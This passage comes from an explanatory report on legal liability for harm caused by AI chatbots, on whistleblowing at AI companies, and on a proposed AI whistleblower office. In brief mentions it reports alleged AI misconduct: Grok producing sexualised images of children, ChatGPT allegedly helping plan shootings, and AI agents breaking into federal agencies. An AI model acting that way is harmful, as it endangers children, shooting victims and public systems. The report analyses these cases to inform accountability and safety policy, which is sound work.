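Lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, involve a more specific internal warning. The February 2026 attack killed eight victims and injured 27 people. About eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to complaints cited by Claims Journal (2026).

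The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police before the shooting. It denies the claims and has said that the account's activity did not meet its threshold for a referral.

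If the claimants can prove their account, they will find it much easier to show foreseeability than in a case about an untested product. They still have to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to protect people it had never dealt with. They could point to *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot company is not a therapist and that its threshold protects users' privacy. The claimants would also have to show that the police could have prevented the attack.

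OpenAI has asked the court to leave the cases to Canadian courts because most of the witnesses and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has blamed OpenAI for 30 of the lawsuits, saying it walked away from mediation.

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's conversations be made public on 8 December. She found no specific, compelling reason for blanket secrecy but allowed redactions of material such as advice on weapons, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). The release may not include what OpenAI's staff wrote about the conversations.

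### The class action over Grok's images

In March 2026, three people sued xAI on behalf of thousands of others whose childhood photographs Grok allegedly turned into sexual images. They accuse the company of breaking federal laws on child sexual abuse material and trafficking, as well as California law. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say xAI refused to adopt safeguards that every other major AI company used.

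The lawyers' public summary relies on xAI's marketing, Grok's published instructions and an outside estimate that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of apparent children in eleven days. It does not cite any xAI employee. Other companies' safeguards could help prove that a safer design was feasible, but an internal warning would be better evidence that xAI knew what Grok was doing and chose not to stop it. Devin Kim, the engineer who says xAI fired him over safety concerns, might be able to describe such warnings, although he left before xAI released the image tools to all users in December 2025.

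xAI will probably repeat its public defence that "bad actors" misused Grok. The claimants' images allegedly came from another company's app that paid to use Grok, so xAI might also argue that the app's owner should have checked what its customers were doing. The claimants reply that the images came from xAI's own model, running on its own servers. No ruling on whether the case can go to trial is publicly known.

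### How a warning affects the main defences

Developers often blame user misuse. In the *Raine* case, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A red-teamer's report that teenagers can easily get around a filter makes it hard for the company to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. A jury can still reduce the damages if it finds that the user was partly at fault.

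Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would probably protect a website that hosted a user's dangerous post. It applies less clearly to a chatbot, because the developer's model writes the answer and the law does not protect a company for content it helped create. A developer could reply that the user's prompt determined the answer. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed, because their claim concerned the company's own design. An employee's warning about a design fault would help a claimant make the same argument.

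The free speech defence is still unsettled. OpenAI has raised it in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. An internal warning could support a claim about conduct, such as a decision to ignore flagged accounts, but it would not strip protection from speech that the First Amendment covers.

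When one company trains the model and another sells the product, each can blame the other. The seller might say the model was badly trained, and the developer might say the seller should have added a filter. The tester's message to her own manager would not prove that the developer knew about the problem. If her company forwarded the message, or if she wrote to both companies as Shane Jones did, both would have known.

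### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but they do not have to prove negligence. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

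A company's knowledge therefore matters less than in an American negligence case, but an employee's warning can still help a claimant. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The tester could help a Paris family explain which records they need. If the company does not comply with the order, the court must presume the product was defective, though the company can rebut that presumption. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents.

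The Directive also covers cases where a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A claimant may then need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company can try to disprove it.

In most EU countries, a company can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company whose own tester had already discovered the defect could hardly use this defence. Companies also generally can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect came from a later update they controlled.

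Injured people can sue the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, such as an AI model. The model's developer can avoid liability if the defect came from how the product's maker designed it.

It is seriously uncertain whether the Directive covers a chatbot's harmful answers, because its introductory text says that information is not a product. A developer might argue that its software worked perfectly and merely gave the user harmful information, while a family would reply that a safe chatbot should have blocked the answer. The EU's highest court will probably have to decide. Older rules still apply to products already on the market in early December 2026, so companies may also dispute whether a heavily updated chatbot counts as a new product.

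The UK is not bound by the Directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover stand-alone software, so a London family might have to prove negligence.

### US proposals on developer liability

Congress has not passed a general law on who pays when an AI product injures someone. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. That definition would settle the question Judge Conway had to answer in *Garcia*, although claimants would still have to prove that the product caused their injury.

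Senator Cynthia Lummis' RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to advise clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about their models, including their known limits. As introduced, the bill would require them to update this information within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure. An employee's dated report could show when those 30 days began.

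The SAFE AI Act, a more recent discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This could cover incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, where the victim had not bought or used the model. A claimant might no longer need an internal warning as evidence of carelessness, but the warning could still support a claim for punitive damages.

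Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but an employee's earlier warning would count against that argument.

### Do lawsuits teach companies not to write things down?

If a written warning can cost a company millions, managers may tell staff to raise concerns by phone or stop running tests that could produce bad results. Some evidence suggests that careful records can count against a company in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases about dangerous cars. Jurors tended to punish companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, even though such analysis is part of careful design.

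A company that didn't know about a danger can still be liable for negligence if it *should* have known, and failing to run an obvious test can itself be negligent. The Raine family makes this kind of argument in criticizing OpenAI's single-question tests. In a design defect case, the company may also need its own tests to prove that the benefits of a design outweighed its risks.

Destroying records is even riskier, because a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In *Epic Games v. Google*, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' internal chats, and he later told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. Some AI laws, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, also require records, so a developer that keeps none may break the law even if no one sues.

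The objection is strongest for punitive damages, which depend on what senior people knew. An executive who never asks for test results is harder to punish than one who reads them and makes a bad decision. Congress reduced a similar problem in medicine with a 2005 law that keeps many hospital safety analyses out of court but leaves patients' original medical records available. An equivalent rule for AI could protect a team's frank discussion of why a chatbot failed, but it should not hide the test results or when managers received them.

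For now, a tester can make her warning more useful to her company, and fairer to it in court, by suggesting a fix along with the failure rate. An engineer can act on a report that "three of 36 long conversations gave instructions, and the attached filter stopped all three." A warning that "we are going to kill someone" may be sincere, but it doesn't help an engineer fix the problem, and a claimant's lawyer can easily quote it against the company.

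## Whether reports and rewards change what companies do

No large study has established whether employees' safety reports usually change what AI companies do, so most of the evidence comes from fraud and safety cases in other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gathers some of it to help governments design a reporting programme for AI.

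### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Each took roughly 90 minutes to three hours of research, mostly in interviews and news reports.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
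|---|---|
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The first report was external | 50% |
| The last report was external | At least 83% |

The figures are ranges because some cases are missing information. The retaliation rate is 57% if none of the unclear cases involved retaliation, and 67% if all of them did.

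Whistleblowers have a reason to tell journalists that they acted on principle. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case, and found that at least a third of the whistleblowers also had a grudge. Money seems to have motivated 27%. But only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so this is weak evidence about what rewards could do.

At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. That may help explain why so many who first reported inside their organisation later went to an outsider.

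Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only successful reports and that their sample favours famous ones. Suppose 1,000 employees each report a fault. Managers quietly fix 600 of the faults and ignore 390, and the other ten employees are fired and become famous. A researcher who studies only those ten will find a retaliation rate of 100%, whatever happened to the other 990. Such a sample also underrepresents anonymous whistleblowers, because people who successfully hide their names rarely appear on a list of notable cases.

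Some of the 30 cases described as "successful" did not clearly succeed. In one, David Lochridge warned that OceanGate's submersible was unsafe. The company fired him in 2018, and he complained to the federal workplace safety agency. OceanGate went on to carry passengers to the *Titanic*, and in 2023 the vessel imploded and killed five people.

### Internal reports and later lawsuits

Most internal reports never become public, so researchers need companies' own records to study them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from a firm that runs internal reporting systems. Companies whose staff used the systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines.

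In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two professors gave figures from an earlier version of the study. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the gap between an average company and one that just makes the top sixth. The company that used the system more had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits a year later and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%.

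These are correlations. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable and tended to have stronger governance. A well-run company might encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for separate reasons, so an AI developer can't assume that a new hotline will cut its legal bills by a fifth.

The study is more useful for interpreting the number of reports a company receives. In these data, a high number was more often followed by fewer problems, though many managers worry that it means a company is badly run. Stubben and Welch also found no evidence that heavy use of internal reporting led to more external reports, which should reassure a company that fears its hotline will teach staff to complain to regulators.

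A reporting channel may do harm if the company doesn't act on the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on reporting systems in organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as many real companies do. One danger is that the system makes a company look compliant while misconduct is widespread. A laboratory game differs greatly from a product launch, but the concern applies to any AI developer that has a detailed reporting policy but can't identify a product it changed because of a report.

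### Who exposes fraud, and whether money helps

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, as many as auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%) together. Journalists exposed 13%, and regulators from outside the financial markets exposed another 13%.

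Employees did well because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work, while an outsider would have had to search for it. A chatbot tester also comes across evidence in the course of ordinary work.

In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues think money explains much of the gap. The government pays for a lot of American healthcare, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Nurses and billing clerks may also spot false invoices more easily than most employees spot false balance sheets, although the gap remained when the researchers controlled for some differences between industries.

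Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found no evidence that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made employees more likely to expose fraud. Their data end only two years after the law passed, so the study may have missed a slow effect. They recommended extending cash rewards to corporate fraud in general, and Congress created the SEC's whistleblower awards later that year.

The best test of rewards is *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), which examined more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012. During that time, three appeals court decisions raised what whistleblowers could expect to gain, but only in the regions those courts covered. The researchers could therefore compare courts in those regions with courts elsewhere.

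People filed 6.9% more lawsuits where rewards rose, and the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case. Dey and colleagues take the longer investigations as a sign that the information was worth pursuing, though they could also mean that the claims were confusing. The share of cases the department joined rose by 3.2% and the share that settled by 3%, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract bad claims. The proportion of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall.

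Dey and colleagues also tracked as many as 1,168 of the whistleblowers. More than a third said their company had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. In the long run, they earned about $6,500 a year (8.6%) less than similar colleagues, while the expected reward was about $140,000. These findings are much less gloomy than those in Dyck and colleagues' paper, where 82% of named employees said they had lost their jobs or had their duties significantly changed, though that figure came from only 17 people.

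The researchers inferred each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood. An AI researcher who loses $2 million in shares may stay in the same house, and this method would miss the loss.

### From fraud to AI safety

These studies apply best to an AI employee who reports a lie. Suppose the homework chatbot company sells its product to a federal agency and knowingly gives false test results to win the contract. The False Claims Act could cover this if the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay. The tester could sue on the government's behalf, and the case would stay secret while the Justice Department investigated. If she won, she could receive a share of the money recovered. The Act also has its own protection against retaliation.

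They apply less well to a warning about a dangerous model, which is a forecast and so is harder to check than an invoice. A court can calculate damages from the money lost to fraud, but there are no damages to recover for a disaster that has not happened. A company that has avoided lawsuits so far may still be taking a very large risk.

In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, so a slow investigation could still stop some of it. But a chatbot company may replace its model several times in that period.

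Employees who report concerns at AI companies probably face retaliation, as they do in other industries, although nobody knows how common it is. The industry is small, so an employee who falls out with one leading developer has few others to apply to.

### How the SEC pays for information

To receive an SEC award, a person must voluntarily give the agency original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The award is 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects. If several people qualify, they share it.

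The SEC can raise the percentage if the information was especially important or if the whistleblower first reported internally. It can lower the percentage if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency starts from the full 30% when it expects an award of $5 million or less and nothing counts against the claimant.

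*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to 30 September 2026. The year before, the agency paid just over $60 million to 48 people. The average therefore rose from about $1.3 million to $2.4 million, although a few very large awards can distort the average. Timing is also unpredictable. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (Whistleblower Network News) reports that the agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026.

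Most people who send a tip never receive anything. The SEC got about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The ratio of 48 awards to 27,000 tips suggests that an employee would be unwise to plan her finances around an award. It does not give a new whistleblower's chances, because awards usually come years after the tip and many tips never had a chance of earning one.

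Paying whistleblowers a percentage of sanctions is a poor way to reward consumer safety reports. Suppose the tester's report leads her company to install a filter and withdraw its false promise to parents, and no fine follows. She has achieved what a safety regulator should want, but with no fine to take 30% of, she would receive nothing. Shane Jones would also have received nothing for his letter about Copilot Designer, which led to no publicly known FTC action. The problem arises even in securities cases. In fiscal 2025, one whistleblower helped SEC staff understand complicated transactions and find key witnesses, but got no money because the agency had not collected any.

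A whistleblower gets no share of a fine, however large, if the agency that imposes it pays no awards. Christopher Wylie revealed how his former employer, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. Katyal describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. An award of 10% of Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC would have been $500 million, but Wylie could not claim one because the FTC pays no awards. Facebook also paid the SEC $100 million over misleading statements to investors about misuse of its users' data. An award in that case could have been $10 million to $30 million, but only for someone who met the SEC's conditions.

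### When an award would cover the risk

A simple calculation gives the smallest sanction at which reporting would make financial sense. The inputs are illustrative, although one of them, $2 million, is about what Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he refused OpenAI's exit terms.

An employee has $2 million of equity and a 60% chance of losing it if she reports. Her expected loss is $1.2 million. There is a 10% chance that her report leads to a sanction, and she would receive 20% of it, so her expected award is 2% of the sanction.

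*Break-even sanction = ($2 million × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = $60 million*

The employee can expect to gain more than she loses only if the sanction exceeds $60 million. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. Even if all of that came from its 235 standalone cases, the average would be $4.7 million, about one-thirteenth of the sanction she would need.

The next table changes one input at a time.

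| Change to the example | Break-even sanction |
|---|---|
| None | $60 million |
| The award is 30% | $40 million |
| The award is 10% | $120 million |
| The chance of a sanction is 2% | $300 million |
| The chance of losing the equity is 20% | $20 million |
| The equity is worth $100,000 | $3 million |
| The equity is worth $20 million | $600 million |

Raising the award from 20% to the SEC's maximum of 30% cuts the break-even sanction by a third, while reducing the chance of losing the equity from 60% to 20% cuts it by two-thirds. For employees with valuable shares, reliable protection from retaliation could therefore do more than the maximum award to make reporting financially worthwhile. A junior tester with only $100,000 in equity could break even on an ordinary SEC case.

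The calculation leaves out delay, legal fees and moral motives. If the award arrives five years after the loss and the employee discounts future money at 8% a year, the break-even sanction rises from $60 million to about $88 million. Legal fees would raise it further. Moral motives lower it. An employee who would accept an expected loss of $400,000 to get a dangerous product fixed needs a sanction of only $40 million. Many people in Beri and Baker's sample reported without any prospect of payment, so most of them presumably either didn't make this kind of calculation or didn't act on it.

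The FTC pays whistleblowers no share of sanctions, so no sanction is large enough to offset an employee's expected loss from reporting. Congress could instead create a fixed payment for anyone who reveals a serious hidden danger, whether or not a fine follows. If the agency had a 10% chance of confirming the danger, the payment would have to exceed $12 million to cover the same $1.2 million expected loss, which would be hard to defend to taxpayers. But if the agency confirmed half of such reports and better protection reduced the risk to the employee's equity to 20%, any payment over $800,000 would be enough.

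### The proposal for an AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker want a central office that would receive and investigate reports from across the AI industry and pay the people who make them. It would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a secure website. They also recommend a ban on retaliation that officials would enforce without waiting for a complaint, and witness protection for people who receive threats of violence. At least 13% of their sample had received such threats.

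They suggest paying more than the SEC's 10 to 30% unless fines are very large, because AI employees may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. The award should always be smaller than the fine, because otherwise an employee and a company could agree to break the law, report it and share the profit.

The office would also advise people before they report. An employee often can't tell whether an unreleased model breaks a rule, and she may be under great stress. An adviser could tell the homework chatbot tester that she has reasonable cause to report the false promise, or that she should repeat her test first. The EU's AI Office already accepts anonymous reports, but the EU's whistleblower rules do not require anyone to pay for reports.

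The office could punish companies only for breaking existing rules, and in the United States it would have few federal AI rules to enforce at first. During that period, a fixed payment for revealing a danger would be more useful than a share of fines.

### Costs of the office, and possible replies

Rewards could attract weak or mistaken reports. Suppose the office receives 1,000 reports, and 50 describe real violations. Its staff recognise 90% of the real ones but wrongly believe 10% of the others. They would open 140 investigations, 95 of them into companies that had done nothing wrong. Each investigation could take up engineers' time and delay a release.

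Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often false reports succeed. If companies expected punishment whether or not they obeyed the rules, they would have less reason to obey them. But opening an investigation is not a punishment. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would reduce the 140 cases to about 50, roughly ten of them mistaken, and the company would still have a chance to respond. The office could also copy the SEC, which can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous award claims and barred five in fiscal 2025.

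Finding enough staff to check reports carefully may be the hardest problem to solve. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would need people who understand how models work, and would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more than any government. Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

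The office would need people who can rerun a test, read a log and notice that an evaluation is missing, but they would not need to know how to build a frontier model. It could borrow some from government bodies that already test AI models. Private evaluators could also help, but many depend on AI companies for access to models, so the office would have to check for conflicts of interest. If it can't find enough qualified people, it should start with a narrow range of reports, such as those alleging false statements about safety tests, because an ordinary investigator can check many of those statements against documents.

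Leaked secrets are a more dangerous risk than wasted time. An office that held reports from every major developer would have a collection of unfixed flaws that any hacker or hostile government would want. Beri and Baker recommend strong cybersecurity, which is necessary but may not be enough, since AI agents have already broken into several federal agencies. A leak would do less harm if the office collected less. For example, it would not need a copy of a model's weights to confirm that a company had skipped a test. Its staff could examine sensitive evidence on the company's own computers and delete technical details once a flaw has been fixed.

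Rewards could also damage trust inside teams. Safety researchers need to share half-formed worries, and they may stop if a colleague could turn one into a claim for several million dollars. In fraud cases, higher rewards did not make whistleblowers less likely to report internally first, which is mildly reassuring. But those whistleblowers worked mostly in fields where staff are not expected to debate whether the product is safe. The office could protect these debates by paying only for evidence of a concealed danger or a broken rule, and by paying more to people who had given their company a chance to fix the problem.

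A percentage award can also tempt an employee to delay reporting, because she earns more if the fine grows with the harm. The SEC deals with this by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. In an AI case, thousands more teenagers could use a faulty chatbot during a few months' delay. A fixed payment, reduced for each month of unjustified delay, would give the tester a reason to report as soon as she has checked her results.
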